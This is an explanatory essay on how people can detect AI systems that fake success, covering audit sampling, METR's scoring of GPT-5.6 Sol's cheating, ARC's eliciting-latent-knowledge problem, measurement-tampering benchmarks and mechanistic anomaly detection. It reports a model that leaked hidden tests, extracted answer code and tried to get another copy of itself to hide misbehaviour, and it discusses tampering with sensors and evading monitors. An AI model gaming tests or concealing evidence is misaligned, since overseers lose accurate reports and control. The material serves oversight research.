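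### AI critics

An AI critic can read far more than a person, but it may overlook something a person would notice. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) asked AI agents to review a scientific manuscript along with its experimental data. The data were fabricated, and the trailing decimal digits of every result were identical, a pattern the paper calls highly obvious to a human reader. Only Claude Opus 4.7, running in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, caught it. The other agents reported smaller flaws instead. Because the test used only one manuscript, it doesn't show how common such oversights are.

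Adding more critics helps less than one might expect, because similar models make similar mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine model judges that agreed so often in their errors that it was worth about two independent votes. A standard formula for averages shows why a larger panel might not fix this. If the errors of every pair of judges have correlation ρ, then n judges are worth

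n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Nine judges are worth two when ρ is about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.3. A different kind of critic, or a person, could add more than another hundred copies.

A critic's verdict also depends on where it looks. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* mentions a tool that checks whether mathematical results are new. The tool missed earlier sources that were not in the collections it searched, so an old result could pass as new.

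Researchers can test a critic by planting errors for it to find. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a benchmark that corrupts known claims in the records of AI research projects and tests whether an AI auditor identifies them. A good score suggests that the auditor can catch fakes like the planted ones, but it may miss other kinds. Earlier researchers had used a detector that reads a model's internal activity to recognize flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, and it scored 99.3% on a measure where 50% is chance. Wen and colleagues tried a similar detector on programs from the RLHF-trained model, and it did little better than chance.

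### Inspecting one outcome in twenty

Thorough checks are expensive, so people usually apply them to a sample. Suppose inspectors choose 5% of outcomes at random, and their inspection always exposes a fake. A single fake escapes with probability 95%. The probability that 60 separate fakes all escape is

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046, or about 4.6%.

The inspectors will therefore almost certainly catch a system that fakes its results regularly, on average at its twentieth fake. They will probably miss a system that fakes only once.

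A factory can accept an audit that has a 95% chance of missing each bad part, because it can scrap nineteen bad parts and then repair the machine. An audit that has a 95% chance of missing the only theft gives little protection to the owner of a vault with one diamond. If the audit comes after the theft, she only learns from a successful one that the diamond is gone.

She can do better by choosing what to inspect. Suppose 10 of 1,000 plans could lose the diamond for good, and she can make 50 inspections. If she inspects those 10 before the vault carries them out, she has 40 inspections left for the other 990. If 60 of those are fakes, the chance that she misses all of them is about 8%, compared with 4.6% before, so she gives up little. But she has to know which 10 plans are dangerous, which is difficult when she can't follow what the plans do.

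The calculation also assumes that inspection always exposes a fake and that no one can predict which outcomes it will cover. If inspection works only 80% of the time, the chance that all 60 fakes escape rises from 4.6% to 8.6%. If the system can tell which outcomes people will inspect, it can fake only the others and never be caught.

A superficial inspection can also miss faults in an outcome that it does cover. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) analyses integrity checks on research papers written by AI agents, with particular attention to numbers that an agent attributed to the wrong evidence. Of 15 papers per agent, 11 by OpenAI's Astra, 6 by GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 by Claude Opus 5.5 passed the overall integrity test. The Opus papers passed about 90% of the individual checks on average, even though 11 of the 15 failed overall. An inspector who made one randomly chosen check on each Opus paper would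 therefore have found nothing wrong about nine times in ten. Many of these failures may be careless mistakes rather than attempts to deceive.

AI companies review much less than 5% of their agents' work by hand. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), OpenAI's reporting implies that 0.001–0.01% of its agents' internal programming runs were escalated for review. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of those. That means people review at most about one transcript in a million. If they chose transcripts at random at that rate, a set of 60 fakes would have a 99.994% chance of escaping review entirely.

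The transcripts people read are not chosen at random, which helps. A fake's chance of reaching a person depends mostly on whether a monitor flags it, and AI agents often review the flagged cases first, which may move the worst ones forward. But a fake that the monitors reliably miss will not reach a person, however many flagged transcripts people read.

### Which fakes survive

Sampling limits how often people look. Even if they look at everything, a search can leave them with mostly fake results.

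Suppose a search produces 1,000 plans that truly succeed, 10,000 that fake success crudely and 100 that fake it well. The routine check passes all of them. Closer inspection exposes every crude fake but none of the good fakes. Now suppose the task is harder and only 10 plans truly succeed, but the number of fakes stays the same.

| | Plans that pass | Genuine share |
|---|---|---|
| Easier task, routine check | 11,100 | 9% |
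| Easier task, closer inspection | 1,100 | 91% |
| Harder task, routine check | 10,110 | 0.1% |
| Harder task, closer inspection | 110 | 9% |

Closer inspection removes the same 10,000 crude fakes on both tasks. The plans that pass are true successes and good fakes, in a ratio of 10 to 1 on the easier task and 1 to 10 on the harder one. A plan chosen at random from those that pass is therefore very likely to be genuine on the easier task but probably a fake on the harder one, even though the inspection works equally well on both.

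Genuine plans make up 9% of those that pass the routine check on the easier task, and 9% of those that pass closer inspection on the harder one. In the first pool, 99% of the fakes are crude, and the owner can remove them by running the closer inspection. The fakes in the second pool are all good ones, which repeating the inspection won't remove, so she needs a new check. If that check exposed 90 of the 100 good fakes, 10 genuine plans and 10 fakes would remain, raising the genuine share to half.

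Stricter checks therefore change which fakes survive as well as how many. If developers then train a system on the results that pass, they reinforce whatever those results have in common, which is mostly real success on the easier task and mostly skilled faking on the harder one. The reading experiment partly fits this pattern, because with most of the passage missing, a correct answer was hard to find but a persuasive argument was not.

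### How to count a caught cheat

After testers catch a fake, they still have to decide how to score it. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, faced this decision in June 2026 when it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consisted of more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

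METR (2026) detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended heavily on what METR did with such runs:

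| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest. Transformer notes that the usual rule puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The most generous rule puts its horizon far beyond the range METR's tasks can reliably measure.

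No rule for scoring cheating fully solves the problem. Counting it as failure may understate what the model can do, since the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Excluding the runs with cheating removed all the data for several long tasks that would have been informative. Counting those runs as successes partly measures the model's skill at defeating the test. Under all three rules, any cheating METR failed to detect counts as success.

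METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions.

### Hardening the sensors

After catching a fake, people can improve the check that missed it. For example, researchers added white lines to the grasping robot's scene, and testers can move hidden answers out of an agent's reach. The larger question is whether an owner could keep improving the checks until tampering with the sensors was harder than protecting the diamond.

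In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano argues for trying to detect tampering. People could install many redundant sensors, study how each might fail, and pay attackers to look for weaknesses. He finds it hard to imagine a human rebellion in the modern world that succeeded and left no trace. Other AI systems could help design the sensors, so people would not face a powerful AI unaided.

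The sensors would also need to do less than it first appears. People would only have to judge whether a particular set of recorded actions and observations might be the result of tampering, so the sensors wouldn't have to reliably signal that a takeover was under way. People could reject anything avoidably odd. They could also watch for plans that build a separate agent to do the tampering, since many of the most worrying plans rely on one.

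One reader of the post suggested that the diamond contain a tag that holds a secret key and continually proves its identity through the camera. A forger would then have to extract the key or reroute the signal between one frame and the next. Christiano agreed that cryptography could help a great deal with intercepted signals, but thought the tag itself was the weak point. The tag must destroy its key when someone attacks it, so it needs sensors that detect the attack.

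He has two larger objections. One is that hardening depends on how the predictor interprets "sensor reading" in unfamiliar situations. If it means whatever is finally stored in a data centre, an AI that takes control of the centre can replace all the evidence, however good the cameras were. The other is that the most capable AI systems would still choose to tamper if they could, and only the defenders' physical advantage would stop them. A mistaken assumption or an outside shock could remove that advantage.

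ARC also warns that repeated hardening could produce systems that work well for a long time and then fail abruptly and catastrophically. The vault's search shows how. The steel shutter scores 0.855 on average. Suppose that, against improved sensors, the false-footage plan works with probability *p* and otherwise leaves an empty pedestal in view. It averages 0.95*p*, which beats the shutter only when *p* is above 0.9. As the AI becomes more skilled and *p* rises from 0.1 to 0.89, the search keeps selecting the shutter, and the owner sees no attempts at tampering. At 0.91, the search switches to the false footage, and the next thief takes the diamond.

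In this example, hardening the sensors protects the diamond as long as it keeps *p* below 0.9. The owner can also raise the threshold by improving the honest plan. If the shutter stopped the thief 99% of the time, the false footage would have to work more than 99% of the time to be the better plan. But from a long run of success, she can conclude only that *p* has been below the threshold so far. To learn how close *p* is to the threshold, she would have to test the sensors against deliberate attacks by a system at least as capable as the one she is worried about.

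METR has a related concern about real models. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for people to notice, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR might worry more, since those models could have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. According to METR, determining whether a model has improved or has only become better at evading monitors requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, so ordinary testing before release is not enough.

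## Fakes hidden from every check people run

Any cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol that passed every check METR ran was hidden in practice, even if METR could have found and run a test that exposed it.

People leave such tests undone for several reasons. They may not know which test they need, as a jeweller might not have known when moissanite was new. The test may take more time or money than anyone wants to spend, for example if an expert needs a week to examine each plan and the vault's AI produces hundreds. It may be too late to run the test. Or someone may have interfered with it, so that people think they have inspected the vault when they have only read a forged report.

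Knowing where to look would help in most of these cases, and the AI that forecast the plan's results may have that information.

### What a correct forecast requires

Suppose a thief will swap the diamond for a glass copy, and the predictor correctly forecasts a normal picture. That forecast alone is little evidence that the predictor represents the swap, because the picture would look the same if no thief came. But a good predictor also correctly forecasts the pictures on nights when the thief drops the copy or forgets to bring it, and to do that it has to represent the swap in some form.

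Christiano and colleagues treat this as a sign that the predictor "knows" about the swap. They don't formally define knowledge, but they list features that strongly suggest it. One is that part of the model's computation reliably varies with the fact in question, and the model predicts better because of it.

As a test case, Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which. One variable might represent whether the diamond is in the room, and another the voltage on a wire. If the predictor forecasts a diamond on the screen because a robber will tamper with the camera, the tampering must affect the probabilities the predictor assigns to these variables. Real neural networks are messier, but Christiano and colleagues see no reason why that would make honest answers easier to get.

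The predictor might also use a shortcut. It might have learned that plans of a certain type always end with a normal picture, without representing why. In that case it would have no knowledge of the swap to report. Roger and colleagues tried to build test cases in which a model must work out the truth before it can predict the measurements. They say that no simple test can confirm that a model does work out the truth first.

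Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. The model predicts outcomes, and developers add a reporter that answers questions using the model's internal state. A solution must add little to the cost of training and leave the predictions about as good as before. Above all, the reporter must not give an answer that the model unambiguously knows is worse than another. The questions concern plain facts, such as whether a diamond is in a room. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks getting answers to such questions may be enough for safety.

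### Two reporters that fit the same labels

The obvious way to train a reporter is to ask it about cases people understand and reward it for matching their answers. Developers could let a weak AI operate the vault, so that people could easily notice any tampering. They would then hope that the reporter also answers truthfully about a much stronger AI's plans.

This training could produce either of two different reporters. A direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. For example, the predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person thinks only of "in the vault", "in the robber's pack" and "out of the country". The translator finds where the diamond is and gives whichever of these descriptions matches that location.

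A human simulator uses only the plan and the predictor's video to predict what a person would conclude from them. If the video shows a diamond and the person would believe it, the simulator's answer is that the diamond is there.

Christiano and colleagues argue that the labels can't be relied on to produce the translator:

1. People can reliably label only the cases they understand.
2. In those cases, what people conclude is true, so the translator and the simulator give the same answers.
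3. Training scores a reporter by how well its answers match the labels, so the two get equal scores.
4. If people mislabel a case, the simulator copies the mistake and the translator doesn't, so the simulator gets the higher score.

The table shows how each would answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?"

| Case | Direct translator | Human simulator | Reliable label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, and people understand the plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
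| Fake, and people understand the plan | No | No | Yes |
| Real, but people don't understand the plan | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fake, but people don't understand the plan | No | Yes | No |

The answers differ only for a fake that people don't understand, and people can't label that case reliably. If they labelled it anyway, they would write "yes" and reward the simulator. More cautious people might refuse to trust any picture that results from a plan they can't follow. The simulator would then give the same uncertain answer for the real diamond and the fake one, which is safer but doesn't help the owner tell them apart.

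The fourth premise matters because labels are never perfect. Suppose people label 10,000 cases, and misleading lighting makes them label 100 fakes as real. The simulator reproduces the error and matches all 10,000 labels. The translator matches 9,900, and training penalizes it for correctly identifying the other 100 as fakes. The simulator gains this advantage only from predictable errors, because it can't anticipate random ones. Developers can discard labels they doubt, but this leaves in the errors they haven't noticed.

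Simply asking a language model whether there is a diamond carries a similar risk. Roger and colleagues expect that, when a model can see more than people can, it would probably answer with what people think. The model learned from human writing, which contains no examples of that question being answered with more than human understanding.

### Teaching people more

If people understood more, they could correctly label some of the fakes that now deceive them. Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to improve people's understanding and describe a case in which each would fail.

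One way to label such fakes correctly is to have a trusted operator run the vault by hand and try to fool other people who watch. The operator can supply the labels because he knows what he did. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulated this observer would give the wrong answer and be penalized for contradicting the operator's label.

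But the reporter could simulate a more thorough person who checks for all 100 weaknesses. It would then catch the operator's tricks whenever the predictor recognized them, so it would score as well as the translator. The reporter would still fail if the vault's AI corrupted the computer's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that no human knows.

People could learn such facts by having AI assistants propose theories, run experiments and explain the results. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that developers can train these assistants safely, which is itself an open problem, but they object to the expense. Training on large amounts of data may produce accurate predictions long before anyone can explain them. For example, training a model to explain why a protein folds as it does might be far more expensive than training one that only predicts its shape.

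ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the missing facts as ones people could eventually understand with enough time or AI help, but not within the available computing budget. A fake that depends on such a fact is hidden because the test that would expose it needs more compute than the budget allows. ARC sets a strict limit because it wants a solution that takes only slightly more compute than training the original system. An owner willing to use ten times as much compute might expose some of these fakes.

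A more speculative proposal, imitative generalization, avoids the slow work of science. A search procedure looks for the change to people's model of the world that would most improve their predictions. People then adopt the improved model and use it to label cases. But the best model may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". It might describe only fields and particles, or use concepts that no human has. People who adopted it could predict the video very well without being able to tell whether the diamond was there.

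Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code for our universe from aliens who are simulating it. People who studied the code as it ran might recognize the parts that correspond to everyday objects, perhaps within a few years. But the researchers want to be able to say how people would know they had found the right correspondence. If people just search for one that fits their labels, they may find the human simulator again.

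### Choosing a reporter by how it works

Developers could instead try to favour the translator by penalising complexity in how answers are computed, since a simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning while a translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But the dictionary gets more complex as the predictor does. If the predictor represents the world as atoms, the rule that picks out "a person in the room" could be more complicated than a model of human reasoning.

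A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness, although Christiano and colleagues find it more promising. The translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, and the researchers can't rule out that clever training questions would make simulation too slow to compete with translation.

They also consider rewarding reporters that use early stages of the predictor's calculation. The predictor works out what happens to the diamond before it works out what the camera shows, so a truthful reporter should be able to answer sooner. Their counterexample is a careful robber who rigs the camera, then steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once he has rigged the camera, the predictor can infer that people will believe the diamond is safe, but may not yet have worked out whether he will take it. A reporter that has learned to answer as early as possible could say "safe" at that point.

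In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited other people to propose solutions. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honorable mentions, totaling $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to survive the counterexamples ARC had already listed. ARC then described new counterexamples that defeated the main families of winning proposals.

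One winning idea starts with a robber who blocks the camera with a screen that plays a film of the diamond. On successive attempts the screen goes up in 1 second, then 0.5, then 0.25, until it rises between two frames and nobody can see it go up. The events hardly change from one attempt to the next, but the simulator's answer suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe". Developers could therefore penalize reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's state changes only slightly. ARC replies that a small change in that state can represent a large change in the world. For example, if the predictor stores facts as sentences, adding "not" to one could change the diamond it represents from safe to stolen.

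### Why honest answers might generalize anyway

ARC rejects a training method if it can describe one coherent case, however unlikely, in which the method fails. Its counterexamples therefore don't show that ordinary training would usually produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy cases would answer hard ones truthfully. The predictor must already understand the situation, and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer. In 2021 Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a solution exists even for the worst case.

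ARC insists on the worst case because it fears that a method could work for AI systems at about human level, then fail soon after they surpass it, leaving little time to find another. But an engineer who needs a reporter for a particular model can reasonably ask what training usually does.

The translator may not usually be the more natural of the two. Simulating a person might be hard for a predictor that learned physics from video, but a language model has learned from an enormous number of examples of what people say. Experiments can help settle which kind of answer training tends to produce.

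### The measurement tampering benchmark

In 2023, Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research built four datasets, including the Python vault, to test whether a detector can find fakes without labelled examples of them. The language models they used had at most 7 billion parameters and are far weaker than current ones.

Each dataset has a trusted part, in which the measurements always agree with the truth, and an untrusted part, in which they sometimes don't. The vault dataset has 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones for training. In 40% of the untrusted programs, all three read-outs correctly indicate a diamond. In another 10%, all three indicate a diamond even though it is gone. The detector has to distinguish these two groups without true labels for the untrusted programs.

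The researchers scored detectors by AUROC, which here is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen real case higher than a randomly chosen fake. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. For the simplest baselines, they trained a model to predict whether all the measurements would be positive, using either the trusted cases alone or all the cases.

The most successful method learns from failed tampering. If two read-outs indicate a diamond and the third doesn't, someone has probably interfered with the measurements. The researchers started with a model that could already predict the read-outs. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to distinguish programs with inconsistent read-outs from trusted ones. When applied to programs whose read-outs all indicated a diamond, the probe scored 0.93 on the vault dataset,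 and two other methods scored 0.91 and 0.89.

The researchers also set a cut-off for the 0.93 probe without using true labels. They aimed to let through 5% of the fakes, and the cut-off let through 3.8%.

Results on the other datasets were worse. The ceiling in the table is the performance of a probe trained with true labels.

| Dataset | What counts as a fake | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vault programs | Every read-out indicates a diamond that is gone | Four methods did much better than the baselines |
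| Stories about an AI with a profit target | The auditor finds money that isn't there | Probes beat the baselines but stayed far below the ceiling |
| Edited texts | A text has features that suggest a certain rule applied, but it didn't | The best probe beat the baselines but stayed below the ceiling |
| Short programs | The program passes every test but is wrong | No method clearly beat the baselines |

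The story results are evidence against the hope that honest answers generalize by default. A probe trained only on trusted stories scored well below 0.5 on the untrusted ones, so it tended to rank fakes above real successes. The vault results also call for caution, because the scores hardly changed when the researchers replaced Python's keywords and symbols with arbitrary letters. They take this as a hint that the models mostly found patterns unrelated to what they had learned about code.

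In the two weakest datasets, failed tampering leaves no strong evidence, so the best method has little to learn from. The same could happen in practice, because an AI rewarded in training for avoiding suspicion would produce few visible failures. Also, no one trained a system to evade these detectors. Roger and colleagues expect their simple methods to fail seriously in some of the central cases of tampering.

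### Quirky language models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to give some answers that contradict the models' own knowledge. Each model was trained to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the question and to make a systematic mistake when the name was "Bob". In the addition task, for example, the mistake is to accept a sum whose first digit is one too high. They trained eight base models on each of 12 such tasks, producing 96 quirky models.

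The researchers then trained probes on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. Alice's answers are correct, so a probe trained on them could learn to detect either the truth or whatever the model is about to answer. These two kinds of probe are as hard to tell apart on the training data as a direct translator and a human simulator. They give different results when Bob's name appears, because the model then answers incorrectly.

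In the hardest version, the probes learned only from the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and faced the hardest quarter of Bob's:

| Probe | Average AUROC on hard questions |
|---|---|
| Trained on Bob's mistaken answers (floor) | 0.53 |
| Best probe trained on Alice's easy questions | 0.79 |
| Trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts (ceiling) | 0.87 |

The best probe closed about 75% of the gap between floor and ceiling, and 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training ones. So the probes' outputs mostly matched the truth even when the model's answers didn't.

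A language model processes text in a series of layers. Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, but those on later layers sometimes tracked the model's wrong answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore proposed using the earliest layer on which a probe performs nearly as well as it does on the best layer. Results also varied by task, with the best method closing 92% of the gap on a question about which hemisphere a city is in, but only 40% on a set of science questions.

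They also tried two probing methods that need almost no labels and so can learn from hard questions as well as easy ones. Each method closed 54% of the gap when it learned only from Alice's easy questions. When the methods learned from all the questions, including unlabelled hard ones, they closed only 15% and 36%.

These results support the view that honest answers can generalize, though the conditions were favourable. Each model had to answer correctly for Alice, so training favoured keeping the truth in a form that is easy to turn into a yes or a no. Training a predictor only to forecast video creates no such pressure.

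### Models that keep secrets

More recent experiments train models to deny what they know. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word did not appear in the training data, so the model had to infer it. They recovered the word by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity.

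A larger study later that year, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), added a model that follows an encoded instruction and refuses to reveal it, and another that has learned the user's gender. The gender model gives advice suited to a woman, for instance, but denies knowing the user's gender. A smaller language model acts as an auditor and has to guess the secret, and the study measured how much each technique helped it.

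In the most effective technique, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model finish the sentence. This requires no access to the model's internals. Another successful technique gets the model to write the user's side of the conversation, where its training in secrecy may not apply. Methods that read the model's internal activity also consistently helped the auditor, but less.

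The success of such a simple trick suggests that these models had learned a habit of withholding information in their normal replies. A human simulator answers "Is the diamond there?" with what a person would think, so it has no secret answer that it would give if someone supplied the first few words. The models' secrets are also easy to put into words, whereas ARC worries about knowledge that nobody knows how to translate. Techniques that work against concealment may therefore do little against a human simulator.

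*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes training a model to have a second persona that reveals information the model has, instead of using an outside decoder to interpret the model's internal activity. The persona can draw directly on the model's internal state. But if developers train it only on cases they can label, it could still learn to give the answers they would believe.

### Experiments with an answer key

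In all these experiments, the researchers knew the truth. Roger and colleagues had true labels for their untrusted cases, Mallen and colleagues knew every correct answer, and Cywiński and colleagues chose the secrets. This is still the usual practice. *MechELK* (2026), for example, reports tests on quirky models and others, and one of its measures is the share of elicited answers that match the ground truth.

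Mallen and colleagues explain that this is hard to avoid because researchers can't measure a method's success on questions that human experts can't answer. So they use questions they can answer and withhold the answers from the method they are testing. The hidden fakes in these experiments are therefore simulated, and the experimenters can expose them at any time.

A method that fails this test probably shouldn't be trusted with real hidden fakes. Passing is weaker evidence, because the test uses facts the experimenters know, while ARC's counterexamples depend on facts people can't understand. Access to the true labels can also influence the choice of method. Roger and colleagues kept the labels out of training but used them to decide which techniques to feature in the main part of their paper. Mallen and colleagues chose their rule for selecting a layer partly because they could see which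 layers gave truthful answers. Someone facing real hidden fakes would have to make these choices without that information.

If a feasible test exists, people can use a probe to choose which outcomes to test, rather than rely on the probe alone. Suppose 1,000 outcomes look genuine but 20 are fakes, and people can inspect only 50 of them. Inspecting a fake always exposes it. If people choose at random, they will find one fake on average. Suppose instead that they rank the outcomes using a probe with an AUROC of 0.93, whose scores for real and fake cases follow bell curves of equal width. If they inspect the 50 most suspicious outcomes, they will find about 12 of the 20 fakes.

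The inspections also provide true labels for cases that had none, so people can check how well the probe works outside the laboratory. But if the vault's search rejected every plan the probe flagged, it would select for fakes that the probe misses, just as it already selects for fakes that the camera misses. And if the probe flags an outcome but the inspectors find nothing wrong, either the probe is wrong or a fake has passed their best test, and they may be unable to tell which.

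## Fakes that no feasible test can find

An owner who can't recognize a skilful fake can still collect cases she knows are genuine, such as footage from nights when nobody came near the vault. ARC has proposed a method, mechanistic anomaly detection, that needs only genuine cases. It looks inside the predictor for the usual reason the diamond appears safe, then flags any plan for which the diamond appears safe for a different reason.

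Detecting a fake doesn't require anyone to have seen it before or to understand it. But a computer must be able to tell the usual reason from the others with a feasible amount of computation. If it can't, some fakes may escape every feasible test, even when the tester can read every number inside the predictor.

### The usual reason

A "reason" here is a fact about the predictor's calculation. ARC asks why this particular network, run on these plans, produces such a specific pattern, in which millions of pixels form a diamond, several cameras show consistent views of it, and the picture barely changes from frame to frame. ARC sets aside explanations based on training, such as that the developers trained the predictor to match real footage, in which diamonds stay put. A simple predictor might produce this pattern because it treats objects as persistent. A more detailed one might simulate light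 reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms.

Suppose the predictor is of the detailed kind, and a robber swaps the diamond for a copy between two frames. The picture stays the same because the robber noted how the diamond looked and made something that reflects light the same way. A stable arrangement of atoms no longer explains the unchanged picture.

The explanation fails even when the diamond is swapped for an atom-for-atom copy. Atoms in a diamond normally stay in place because the forces between them resist small disturbances, but the swap is an enormous disturbance that happens to end in the same arrangement. Because the method examines a forecast that includes the swap, it might flag a copy that no test of the stone could expose.

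Let f(x) measure how strongly the predictor, given plan x, forecasts a safe-looking diamond. Over the trusted cases, f varies around its average, E[f]. For a new plan x*, the method tries to determine how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from whatever explains the variation among the trusted cases. Unlike ordinary anomaly detection, which flags unusual inputs, mechanistic anomaly detection flags inputs that the model handles in an unusual way. It could therefore pass an unusual plan that protects the diamond and flag a routine-looking one that doesn't.

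ARC suggested several tests of the idea. One is to recognize inputs that set off hidden behaviour in a model. Another uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules, in which a small pattern called a glider travels diagonally. In the trusted cases, one glider passes a sensor and reaches a second sensor exactly 200 steps later. The method has to flag cases in which two separate gliders hit the two sensors with the same timing. An ordinary classifier could probably learn the difference from labelled examples of both, but the task is harder for a method that has seen only the single-glider cases.

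### Two ways to pass the Fermat test

Christiano's best example of two mechanisms that might be hard to tell apart comes from number theory. Fermat's little theorem states that if n is prime and a is not a multiple of n, then aⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. For example, if n is 7 and a is 2, then 2⁶ = 64 = 9 × 7 + 1. The Fermat test picks a random value of a and checks the remainder. Repeated squaring makes this fast even when n has hundreds of digits.

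If a is smaller than n, any remainder other than 1 proves that n is composite, but a remainder of 1 doesn't prove that n is prime. For example, the composite number 341, which is 11 × 31, passes the test when a is 2. As Sutherland points out in lecture notes on primality testing, it fails when a is 3, which gives a remainder of 56.

For some composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, changing a doesn't help in this way. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes for every a that shares no factor with it:

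1. By Fermat's theorem, a² leaves remainder 1 on division by 3, a¹⁰ leaves 1 on division by 11, and a¹⁶ leaves 1 on division by 17.
2. All three exponents divide 560, since 560 = 2 × 280 = 10 × 56 = 16 × 35. So a⁵⁶⁰ leaves remainder 1 on division by 3, by 11 and by 17.
3. Therefore a⁵⁶⁰ − 1 is a multiple of 3, 11 and 17, and so of 561.

A prime passes because its only prime factor is itself, while 561 passes because of a coincidence among its three prime factors. The test returns the same result for both, so the result doesn't show which reason applies.

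Any value of a that shares a factor with 561 reveals that 561 is composite, and 240 of the numbers from 1 to 560 share one. But very few values of a share a factor with a Carmichael number whose prime factors are all large. Christiano also uses a version of the test that checks whether aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n, and Carmichael numbers pass that version for every a.

A stronger test exposes them. According to a chronology in Stanford lecture notes, Gary Miller and Michael Rabin arrived at it at roughly the same time, in 1976. It looks at the steps on the way to aⁿ⁻¹ as well as the final remainder. For 561, start with 2³⁵ and keep squaring:

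| Power | Remainder on division by 561 |
|---|---|
| 2³⁵ | 263 |
| 2⁷⁰ | 166 |
| 2¹⁴⁰ | 67 |
| 2²⁸⁰ | 1 |

The last step shows that 67² leaves remainder 1 on division by 561, which would be impossible if 561 were prime. If x² leaves remainder 1 on division by n, then n divides x² − 1, which equals (x − 1)(x + 1). A prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors, so if n were prime, x would have to leave remainder 1 or n − 1. Here 66 × 68 is 8 × 561, but 561 divides neither 66 nor 68. It shares the factor 33 with 66 and the factor 17 with 68, which gives 561 = 33 × 17.

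Stanford's *Primality Tests* states that any composite number, including a Carmichael number, passes one round of this test with probability at most 1/4. Twenty independent rounds reduce that probability to less than one in a trillion. *Uncertainty can be Better than Certainty* (Brent, 2010) recounts that in 2002 Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena found a fast test that involves no chance.

### A search that finds 1729

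Carmichael numbers are rare. Below 10,000 there are 1,229 primes and seven Carmichael numbers, so 99.4% of the numbers in that range that always pass the Fermat test are prime. Someone who knew only that test could reasonably assume that any number that passes does so because it is prime.

Now suppose she asks an AI system for an odd number below 10,000 that always passes and is also the sum of two positive cubes. The only one is 1729, which equals 1³ + 12³. It is a fake, since it also equals 7 × 13 × 19. The second condition excludes every odd prime, because a³ + b³ always factors into (a + b)(a² − ab + b²).

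The system could find 1729 by trying numbers in turn and running the test on each. It wouldn't need any representation of "composite" or "Carmichael number". In a post for ARC, Christiano worries that a search for plans could work in the same way:

| Search for a prime | Search for a plan |
|---|---|
| The number passes the Fermat test | The sensors show smiling people |
| The number is prime | The people are happy |
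| The number is a Carmichael number | Someone has tampered with the sensors |
| The number must also meet an extra condition | The plan must also be one the system can carry out |

If the predictor cannot tell happy people from tampered sensors, a reporter has no latent knowledge to translate. However strongly developers reward honest answers, training cannot produce a reporter that draws the distinction if no algorithm that training could find does so. Better tools for reading the predictor would have the same problem. Christiano expects that methods in which AI systems help people judge plans would also fail, though perhaps less dangerously. People using them might reject predictors they can't interpret and end up with a weaker system rather than a tampered one.

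### Tampering without knowing

One reader of Christiano's post objected that tampering no feasible test can find is a problem of capability, not alignment. If someone could interfere with cameras through an unknown force that never failed and left no trace in the training data, an AI system couldn't learn about the force from that data, so nobody should expect it to give a warning. The system also couldn't tamper by a method it didn't know. On this view, people would eventually catch someone using the force, add the case to the training data, and get a better predictor.

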